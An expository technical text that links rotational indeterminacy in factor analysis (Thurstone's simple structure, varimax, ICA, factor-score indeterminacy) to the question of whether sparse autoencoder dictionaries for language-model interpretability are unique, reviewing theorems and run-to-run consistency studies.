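A model with uncorrelated factors of unit variance implies the covariance matrix ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that QQᵀ = I. If ΛQ replaces Λ, the implied covariances are

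(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

which is what they were before. Each pupil's factor scores change from f to Qᵀf, and since ΛQQᵀf = Λf, the model reproduces the same marks.

Suppose reading and spelling depend on verbal ability, and algebra and geometry depend on mathematical ability, each with a loading of 0.8. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives the loadings on the right.

| Test | Verbal | Mathematical | Rotated factor A | Rotated factor B |
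|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| Spelling | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.566 |

The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. For reading and spelling, this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the original solution and 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 in the rotated one. For reading and algebra, it is 0 in the original solution and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 in the rotated one.

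The two solutions suggest different theories of intelligence. The original has two separate abilities, while the rotated version has a general ability that helps with every test and a second factor that contrasts mathematical with verbal skill. The correlations among the four tests can't be used to choose between them, because both solutions fit equally well, as does a rotation by any other angle.

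Rotating m uncorrelated factors involves choosing m(m − 1)/2 independent angles, which is one angle for two factors and ten for five. If the factors may correlate, the number of free choices doubles.

### Simple structure

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves the fewest non-zero loadings. He called this "simple structure", and wrote in 1947 that the idea had met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reproduces his five criteria for it. For example, every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and for any two factors only a few tests should load on both.

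Thurstone checked these criteria by eye. In a plot of the tests by their loadings on two factors, simple structure appears as two streaks of points running out from the origin. The analyst rotates the axes to lie along the streaks. If the points fill a circle evenly, no position of the axes is convincing.

Simple structure is partly testable. With m factors, a suitable rotation can always produce m(m − 1)/2 zero loadings, so only zeros beyond that number restrict the correlations. The school example has four zeros, three more than rotation guarantees. Together they imply that neither verbal test correlates with either mathematical test, which real marks could easily contradict. But the rotated solution implies the same correlations, so the data can show that a simple description exists but not that it is the true one. Believing that it is true depends on a view about how abilities work.

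### Varimax and its relatives

Henry Kaiser, who also proposed the eigenvalue rule, replaced Thurstone's judgement by eye with a formula in 1958. Varimax chooses the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, added up over the factors:

V = Σₖ [ mean(λₖ⁴) − (mean(λₖ²))² ]

where λₖ stands for the loadings on factor k. V is large when each factor has some large loadings and many near zero. In the original school solution, the squared loadings on each factor are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, so V is 0.1024 per factor, or about 0.205 in total. In the rotated solution every squared loading is 0.32 and V is zero. Varimax therefore picks the verbal and mathematical factors.

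Varimax is an orthogonal rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated. Verbal and mathematical ability probably correlate, so many psychologists prefer oblique rotations, which let the factors correlate. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems* (Liu, Wallin and colleagues, 2022) studies oblique rotations that minimise the sum of |λ|ᵖ over all loadings, with p between 0 and 1. When p is 1, this is the sum of the absolute loadings. In the school example, that sum is 3.2 for the original solution and 4.53 after the 45-degree rotation. The sum of the squared loadings is 2.56 for both, so it can't be used to choose between them.

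Liu and colleagues prove that if every test really loads on at most one factor, any of these criteria recovers the true loadings, up to the order and sign of the factors. If some tests load on several factors, the sum of absolute values can pick the wrong rotation, as it does in their example with seven variables and two factors, where p = 0.5 finds the right one. They also show that penalised estimation, which fits the data and penalises large loadings at the same time, converges to their method as the weight on the penalty shrinks to zero.

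All these programs return an answer for any data, including data with no simple structure. Unless the analyst checks for the extra zeros, the choice of criterion is a convention.

### Rotations fixed by decree

Econometricians often fix the rotation by requiring particular loadings to be zero. Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes (2023), in *When it counts*, propose a flexible version called the generalised lower triangular form. In the table of loadings, each factor's first non-zero loading from the top must be positive and in a different row from every other factor's. They prove that, once Ψ is known, every set of loadings has exactly one rotation of this form. No data could contradict this form, so choosing it is purely a convention.

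Kaufmann and Pape (2025), in *A geometric approach to factor model identification*, object that the result depends on the order in which the analyst lists the variables, and that the required form can destroy a sparse pattern that is really there. Suppose we add a fifth test, word problems, that loads 0.5 on both verbal and mathematical ability. If word problems come last, the required form keeps the verbal and mathematical factors. If they come first, the form makes them load on only one factor. This takes a 45-degree rotation, which gives the other four tests loadings of plus or minus 0.566 on both factors. The order of the tests would then determine which of the two theories of intelligence the loadings support.

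Before dealing with rotation, the analyst has to split each test's variance into a shared part and a unique part, and the original four tests don't determine that split. Each factor has only two tests, so verbal loadings of 0.9 and 0.711 would fit as well as 0.8 and 0.8. Any q factors together need at least 2q + 1 variables with non-zero loadings, a condition that Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues take from a 1992 result by Manabu Sato. That means three variables for one factor, five for two and seven for three. With word problems included, each factor has three variables and the pair has five, so the example meets the condition. For loadings in the generalised lower triangular form, meeting it is also enough to determine the split, apart from exceptional values.

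The rule matters for counting factors because one can always add a factor without changing the fit. For example, if spelling gets a factor of its own with a loading of 0.3, and its unique variance is reduced from 0.36 to 0.27, every variance and correlation stays the same. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues use the rule to spot such spurious factors, which have too few loadings to satisfy it. So the true number of factors in a factor model can only mean the smallest number that reproduces the covariances.

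Sparse loadings are often not enough to determine a factor model. In *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, Sturma counted 562 patterns of zeros, for up to seven variables and three factors, that would rule out rotation if the unique variances were known. Only 174 of them determine the loadings from the covariances, up to sign. The others don't because they leave the unique variances undetermined.

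That count also assumes the analyst knows where the zeros are. If not, two sparse patterns may fit equally well. Kaufmann and Pape give an example with ten variables and four factors in which a loading matrix with ten zeros can be rotated into one with eight, some of them in different places.

### Factors that aren't Gaussian

Rotations can't be told apart by covariances alone, but the data contain other information. In 1956 Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well when the factors follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. A cloud of points from two independent Gaussian factors of equal variance is round, so it looks the same after any rotation. The Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables with this symmetry, a result that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell in 1860.

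Suppose two independent factors are each zero in 90% of cases, 3.16 in 5% and −3.16 in 5%, so each has a variance of 1. If we plot one factor against the other, most cases lie on the two axes, like Thurstone's streaks. After a 45-degree rotation, the new factors are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. Whenever exactly one of the original factors is active, both new factors are active, each with a size of 2.24. An analyst who looks beyond correlations can see from this dependence that something is wrong with the rotated pair.

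Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this clue. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for the combinations of measurements that are least Gaussian. One common measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian, 10 for the factors just described, and 6.5 after the rotation.

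If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, ICA determines them up to order, sign and scale. If several are Gaussian, those can still be rotated among themselves, but the rest stay fixed. In *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, Forré (2026) proves that under the stricter condition that no factor contains an independent Gaussian part, the result holds even with added Gaussian noise. The theorem also requires the columns of loadings to be linearly independent, so there can't be more factors than measurements.

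Rohe and Zeng use the same idea to defend varimax. They prove that if the factors are independent and have kurtosis above 3, varimax applied to principal components recovers them from unlimited data, up to order and sign. They also show that any variable with a finite fourth moment that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has kurtosis above 3. On this view, Thurstone was informally testing the condition that makes the rotation recoverable when he looked for streaks.

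In their main example, the data record which of 102,660 words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. They computed 50 principal components, dropped twelve that a few unusual articles dominated, and kept eight of the rest because of a gap in the scree plot. Plots of pairs of components showed clear streaks, and varimax rotated the components to line the streaks up with the axes.

The assumptions that factors are independent and non-Gaussian can be false. If no rotation makes the factors independent, the model is wrong. The assumptions can also be nearly true but of little use. For example, if verbal ability is the sum of many small independent influences, its distribution will be close to Gaussian, and finding the right rotation will take a great deal of data. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) shows that success in finding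 the rotation depends on the sample size, the number of factors and how far their kurtosis exceeds 3.

### Factor scores stay uncertain

Even if an analyst knows the number of factors, every loading and every unique variance, and has settled the rotation, the pupils' marks do not determine their factor scores. The model explains each pupil's p marks with m factor scores and p unique parts, so there are always more unknowns than marks. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, traces this problem to Edwin Wilson's review of a 1927 book by Charles Spearman, the founder of factor analysis.

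The best linear prediction of verbal ability in the school example is 0.49 times the sum of the standardised reading and spelling marks. When each test loads on a single factor, the squared correlation between such a prediction and the factor is

ρ² = S / (1 + S), where S = Σ λ²/ψ

Here ψ is a test's unique variance, and the sum runs over the tests of that factor. For two tests with loadings of 0.8, S is 3.56 and ρ² is 0.78. That is above the minimum of 0.5 that *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) suggests, but just below the 0.8 to 0.9 that it describes as more reasonable.

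The predicted scores don't behave as the model says factor scores should, since their variance is 0.78 and the model requires 1. One can repair this by adding a random number with variance 0.22 to each pupil's score, independent of the marks. Subtracting the same number works just as well. Both sets of scores then satisfy every equation of the model, but the correlation between them is only

2ρ² − 1 = 0.56

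Louis Guttman used this quantity as an index of indeterminacy. It is the lowest possible correlation between two sets of scores that both satisfy the model. When ρ² is 0.5, it is zero, so two researchers could assign pupils uncorrelated scores on the same factor.

The table applies the formula to different numbers of tests per factor.

| Tests per factor | Lowest correlation, loadings of 0.8 | Lowest correlation, loadings of 0.4 |
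|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Psychometricians disagree about how serious this is. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that a factor score is a random quantity, so the analyst only has to report a range of plausible values. Michael Maraun replied in 1996 that many different variables satisfy the model, so the model doesn't determine which of them it describes. Peeters agrees that analysts should report the uncertainty, but argues that this doesn't remove the problem and that loadings alone aren't enough to establish what a factor means.

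Peeters proves that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of measured variables grows without limit, provided that the number of factors stays finite, each factor keeps a fixed share of the variables, and the loadings of those variables don't become negligible relative to the noise. Peeters concludes that the factor model may suit data with thousands of variables better than ordinary questionnaires. Forcing loadings to zero makes the indeterminacy harder to remove, because fewer variables then measure each factor.

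### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

Without its sparsity penalty, an autoencoder's latents could be rotated as freely as factors can. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for a linear autoencoder whose decoder W has perpendicular columns of length 1. Replacing W with WQ, where Q is a rotation, changes the latents but leaves every reconstruction the same. A linear probe, which predicts some property from a weighted sum of all the latents, performs exactly as well after the rotation. So neither good reconstruction nor a successful linear probe can show that the individual latents are the right ones.

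The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) restricts rotation. If one latent is active at 1 and the rest are off, a 45-degree rotation with another latent gives two activations of size 0.71. The reconstruction is the same, but the sum of absolute activations rises from 1 to 1.41, and the number of active latents (L0) rises from one to two. Some rotations would also need negative activations, which ReLU doesn't allow. The whole dictionary of a well-trained SAE therefore can't be rotated freely.

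An SAE resembles Rohe and Zeng's version of factor analysis more than Thurstone's because its sparsity is in the activations. It also shares a weakness with varimax, since its penalty favours sparse latents whether or not the model's own features are sparse. A researcher can partly check the result by training the SAE again. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary and activations, up to order and sign. Passing this test is necessary for finding the model's true features but not sufficient, because every run could produce the same wrong dictionary.

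Peeters's remedy for uncertain scores needs many measured variables for each factor, so it isn't available for SAEs, which usually have more latents than the activation vector has dimensions. Without sparsity, infinitely many sets of latent activations would reproduce the same vector. Barez and colleagues point out that several sparse combinations can still give the same output if the dictionary's directions are too similar, though uniqueness theorems exist for dictionaries that meet stricter conditions.

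Axes can still be rotated freely within a feature that spans several dimensions. If the feature's values are spread evenly around a circle, every pair of perpendicular axes in that plane is equally sparse on average, so the average sparsity penalty is the same for every pair.

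## Does sparsity make the set of features unique?

A sparsity penalty stops researchers from freely rotating a whole dictionary, but a very different dictionary might still fit the same activations equally well. Mathematicians have found conditions that rule this out, but these assume ideal data and perfect training, so researchers also check real SAEs by training the same one several times and comparing the dictionaries.

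### When a vector has only one sparse description

Suppose we already know the dictionary. It has n directions in a d-dimensional space, and n is larger than d, so infinitely many weighted sums of the directions give the same vector. If we allow at most k directions to have nonzero weight, there may be only one such sum.

Whether a vector has only one sparse description depends on the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent group of directions. A group is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of its members equals zero, with weights that aren't all zero. If two different weighted sums of at most k directions gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would show that some group of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent. That is impossible if the spark is greater than 2k, so every vector then has at most one description with k or fewer active directions.

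The three colour arrows from the earlier example of superposition have a spark of 3, because they add up to zero but no two are parallel. The guarantee therefore covers only one active colour. It fails for two because red plus green equals minus blue. Mixtures of two colours are unambiguous only because the amount of a colour can't be negative. ReLU helps in the same way by keeping an SAE's activations from being negative, but the classical theorems don't rely on this constraint.

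Finding the spark of a large dictionary is computationally intractable, so researchers often use its coherence instead. Coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. It is 0 if they are all perpendicular and 1 if two are parallel. David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that the spark is greater than 2k whenever μ(2k − 1) is less than 1. This test is too strict for SAEs. A dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, a common size for small language models, has a coherence of at least 0.035, by a bound that Lloyd Welch published in 1974. The test therefore can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 14 active latents, and many SAEs of this size use 32 or more.

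The restricted isometry property also rules out near ties. A dictionary D has it at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k non-zero entries. This means that any 2k directions behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If δ is below 1, the spark exceeds 2k. If δ is small, two clearly different sparse descriptions also give clearly different vectors, so a little noise can't turn one into the other.

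### When the dictionary itself is unique

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the activations. Hillar and Sommer prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) that a spark greater than 2k is also enough for this if the data are varied enough. Any dictionary of n directions that reproduces the data exactly with k active at a time must then be the original one, up to order and scale.

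For k = 1 the proof is short. Each example is a multiple of one direction, so any other dictionary of n directions that also uses one direction per example must contain a direction parallel to each of the originals. No two originals are parallel, so the two dictionaries must be the same except for the order and scale of their directions.

When k is larger, examples that use the same k directions span a k-dimensional subspace. The rival set has only finitely many groups of k directions, so given enough examples, at least k of them must use the same rival group, which then spans the same subspace. Hillar and Sommer show that if every group of k original directions has a matching rival group, the overlaps between the subspaces determine each individual direction.

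The theorem requires a great deal of data. Its main version uses k·C(n, k)² specially chosen examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions out of n. For 16 directions with three active, that is 940,800 examples. With random activations, (k + 1)·C(n, k) examples are enough, or 2,240 in the same case. But for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active, C(n, k) is greater than 10¹⁸⁰, so no real dataset could meet either requirement. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives only a sufficient number.

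In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) extend the result to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, any dictionary of the right size that fits the data to within the noise has directions that differ from the original ones by an amount at most proportional to the noise. They show that when d is at least 2k and there is enough data, the problem is well posed in Hadamard's sense for almost all dictionaries and activations. No dictionary with fewer than n directions can fit such data with k active at a time, so n is determined once k is known.

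A researcher can overestimate n and still recover many of the true directions. If the learned dictionary has s surplus directions, it contains close copies of at least n − (r − 1)s of the true ones, where r is the number of different groups in which each direction must appear in the data. With 1,000 true directions, r = 3 and 100 surplus directions, the dictionary contains close copies of at least 800 true directions. This lower bound falls to zero at 500 surplus directions, so it guarantees nothing for an SAE with several times too many latents. Checking whether a given dictionary meets the conditions is also intractable in general.

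### Exact dictionaries of other sizes

These theorems fix k in advance. SAE researchers don't know k, so another choice of k might lead to another exact dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that the alternatives are limited. They suppose that every activation vector is an exact weighted sum of at most K out of M directions, with no negative weights, and call these directions atoms. Under further assumptions, their Theorem 1 has these consequences:

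- No exact dictionary of any size can manage with fewer than K active directions on every input.
- The only exact dictionary with M directions and at most K active is the set of atoms.
- An exact dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active directions on some input.

If K is 32, for example, dropping even one atom means that some input needs at least 64 active directions, so allowing a few inputs one or two extra directions isn't enough. In the proof, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the directions in the rival set that reproduce it. They then show that if the rival set always uses fewer than 2K directions per input, every atom can be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival set has at least M directions.

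The theorem still allows exact dictionaries with more than M directions and at least K active. It also depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real language model.

| Assumption | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Every activation vector is an exact sum of atoms | SAEs always leave some error, though the SAE may be at fault |
| Every atom is a single direction | Some known features spread over several dimensions |
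| No input uses more than K atoms | Nobody has established such a limit for a language model |
| No 2K atoms are close to linearly dependent | Related features may have similar directions |
| Every group of K atoms occurs together, in varied amounts | Some features exclude each other, and others always occur together |

The last assumption, which Peng and colleagues call richness, is the least plausible. A text about greyhounds is also about dogs, so the "greyhound" atom never appears without the "dog" atom. Let a₁ and z₁ be the direction and activation for "dog", and a₂ and z₂ those for "greyhound". Then for any λ of zero or more,

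z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

The right-hand side uses the same number of directions, its activations are still non-negative, and each is active on the same inputs as before. But the direction for "greyhound" has changed. Peng and colleagues give this identity and conclude that, with such hierarchies, the data determine when each feature is active but not its exact direction. The number of features in this example is still two.

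Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that atoms exist, and that its conclusion is strong enough to be taken as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. They argue that atoms exist using a further theorem about approximate dictionaries of increasing size and tests with two text-embedding models.

### One dictionary, several sets of activations

Even if SAEs agree perfectly on the dictionary, they might not agree on which latents are active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Comparing dictionaries would not reveal this difference, because both encoders use the same one. The result is compatible with Theorem 1, because Peng and colleagues consider only dictionaries in which sparse descriptions are unique.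 Whether an SAE's active latents are uniquely determined therefore depends on which kind of dictionary it learns.

Checking the restricted isometry property would mean examining every group of 2k latents, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proposes an approximate version that covers only groups formed from the latents active on two actual inputs. One measure of how far a group departs from the property is the sum of a latent's squared cosines with the others in the group, averaged over the latents. This is zero if the latents are all perpendicular and would be about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a small language model, it was 0.18.

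The paper also proves that if two SAEs satisfy the approximate condition and reconstruct almost perfectly, their dictionaries and activations nearly agree. Unlike Theorem 1, this result doesn't require the inputs to include every combination of latents, but for each latent there must be pairs of inputs that have only that latent in common. Hierarchies violate this assumption too, because two texts about greyhounds always share the "dog" latent as well.

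The researchers then modified the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative activations, added a penalty based on the isometry measure, and replaced the encoder with one that refines its output over five rounds. They tested each version with 4,096 latents, both on synthetic data built from 4,096 known directions and on activations from Pythia-160M. In the table, "directions" is the average cosine similarity between matched latents from two runs. "Active latents" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs.

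| Version | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active latents | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With isometry penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-round encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full version was almost perfectly consistent on the synthetic data. On Pythia it was the least consistent of the four, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Its overlap of 0.38 means that two runs typically share about 22 of the 40 latents active per input. The simplest change, allowing negative activations, gave the most consistent results on Pythia, with about 31 shared.

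The researchers blame the optimisation, since the better encoder can clearly reach low error. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may have several equally good sparse descriptions, and a more flexible encoder might find more of them. The synthetic data was built from an exact dictionary, so success there doesn't show whether Pythia has one.

### Training the same autoencoder again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of one SAE one to one with those of the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner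 in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so two matched latents can still differ noticeably. But random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close, so the matches aren't accidental.

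With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell more and more slowly as SAEs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the data much better than one that falls to zero.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description predicted its activity well. The closest latent in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Latents that appeared in more runs were easier to interpret on average, but any single run misses some that a person would find meaningful.

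Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima, so training can settle on different dictionaries. These results don't refute the uniqueness theorems, which concern dictionaries that fit the data perfectly or nearly so. But they do mean that the theorems are of little use to someone who has trained one SAE and wants to know whether its latents are the only possible ones.

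Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers can get much higher agreement between runs if they aim for it. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and chose the settings that gave the most consistent runs. For TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.80. This isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of latents above a similarity threshold, not an average. The 0.80 also comes from a different layer and a dictionary half as wide, and Paulo and Belrose found that narrower dictionaries agree more.

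Both teams found that common latents are more stable than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' data, the average cosine was 0.96 for the 33 most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the 127 rarest. They also had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, and pairs below 0.11 scored 1.7, so differences in direction usually reflect differences in meaning.

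Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. The results may differ partly because Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency.

Training details can affect the agreement between runs as much as the type of SAE does. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, report an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between runs of a TopK SAE on DINOv2, an image model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports 0.84 for a TopK SAE on a model from the same family. A low figure from one laboratory may therefore be due more to its training procedure than to the model.

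### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent in one has a match in the other. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. They could then estimate each latent's reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 runs that contain a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

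On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. The other 38% were in between.

Individual unstable latents matter little. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing a set of stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Automatically written descriptions of the unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable latents.

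The unstable latents of different runs nevertheless seem to occupy the same region of activation space, divided up differently in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main subspace that these latents span in one run and found that it captured the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those of the original run. The region is fairly large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents.

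Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a synthetic experiment. They built 32-dimensional data from 100 known features, with eight active at a time. Eighty of the features had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Across runs, the SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3 and the uniqueness theorems don't apply to those 20. A researcher who counted only stable latents would find about 80 of the 100 features.

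Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. Their results for the same layer of GPT-2 show that the type of SAE also makes a large difference. JumpReLU, in the last row, is a version of ReLU in which each latent has its own learned threshold.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
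| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

For TopK, allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction but makes the dictionary less stable. This fits the theory, since a larger k makes uniqueness harder to guarantee. But JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK does with 80 active latents, and it has about a third as many unstable latents. At least some of the instability must therefore come from the training method and not from GPT-2.

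### More data and steadier methods

Too little training seems to explain only part of the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma 2 2B, the share of matched latents was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with these smaller amounts of data, so an SAE can reconstruct well while most of its latents still don't match those of an SAE trained for much longer.

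These percentages measure agreement with one particular reference, so they don't measure how well two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would agree with each other. They may also be higher than independent runs would produce. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights.

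Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same latents as the amount of data grows. But they assume that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique, so the theorem is not evidence for uniqueness.

Fel and colleagues changed the SAE itself. Their archetypal SAE requires each latent's direction to be a weighted average of actual activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. They report that a relaxed version, which lets the directions differ slightly from these averages, reconstructs as well as an ordinary SAE and is much more stable. The constraint helps because it reduces the number of dictionaries that training can produce. Factor analysts can similarly make loadings unique by requiring some of them to be zero, but neither constraint has to match how the data arose.

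*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) puts the latents in a fixed order. The SAE must reconstruct activations from the first latent alone, from the first two, and so on, so the most useful latents come first. Wang, Quach and colleagues prove that the best such SAE recovers the true directions in order of frequency if the spark condition holds and activations are non-negative.

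On Gemma 2 2B, the ordered SAE's early latents were more stable than those of comparable SAEs. This advantage disappeared somewhere between the 1,024th and 2,048th of the 4,096 latents, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAE was less stable. Ordering can't solve the main problem, since researchers already ignore the order of latents when they match two dictionaries.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAE runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. With more training, some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

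### What agreement between runs shows

A latent that keeps reappearing is unlikely to be an accident of the random start. It could still be an artefact that any SAE would produce from the same text, so Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply. Most stable latents in the real GPT-2 must therefore depend on something it learned. Automatically written descriptions could score well even for the random model, so a convincing description is weaker evidence of this than reappearance is.

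Disagreement between runs is harder to interpret. In a synthetic test with 80 true features, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 between the true features and their best-matching latents, but only 0.77 between matched latents from two runs. Each run had recovered nearly all the true features, but the spare latents differed between runs.

Song and colleagues suggest, based on such tests, that agreement between runs is a practical lower bound on agreement with the truth. A toy experiment by Wang and colleagues contradicts this. They built data from 100 known directions, and the ordinary SAEs agreed with each other better (0.57) than with those directions (0.48) because the runs had made some of the same mistakes.

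All the runs in such a comparison use the same data, loss and kind of SAE, so they share any bias these introduce. Principal component analysis is an extreme case. It normally gives identical directions every time it is run on the same data, but that doesn't make them the model's features. To find out whether a model uses a latent, researchers have to change the latent's activation and see how the output changes. Gerasimov and colleagues' removal experiments do this for stable latents as a group, but removing any directions that carry much of the variance would probably do similar damage.

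Lewis Smith's example of a model with three colour features and three shape features shows how SAEs can agree on the wrong dictionary. If every input has one colour and one shape, always at the same strength, the model has only nine different activation vectors. An SAE with one latent per combination can reproduce them exactly with one latent active at a time. By Hillar and Sommer's argument for k = 1, this dictionary is unique.

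An SAE with six latents, two of them active at a time, can also reproduce the vectors exactly by using the model's own directions. But adding any vector to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves every colour-shape sum unchanged, so infinitely many other six-latent dictionaries fit equally well. Repeated runs could therefore find the same nine combinations but different directions for the six features the model really has.

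## What happens to the features when the dictionary is made larger?

Retraining an SAE at the same width changes some of its latents, and retraining it at a larger width changes them more systematically. A larger dictionary can have latents for features that the smaller one missed. It can also replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, leave gaps in a broad latent, or combine independent features into a single latent.

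### New latents and split latents

Templeton and colleagues found that a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found that a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in their dictionary of 768 responds to words like "suggest" and "note", and its cosine similarity to the "make sure" latent is only 0.35. Squared error is higher when the "make sure" latent is active than when it isn't, by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one, so the smaller one was missing information that the larger one captures.

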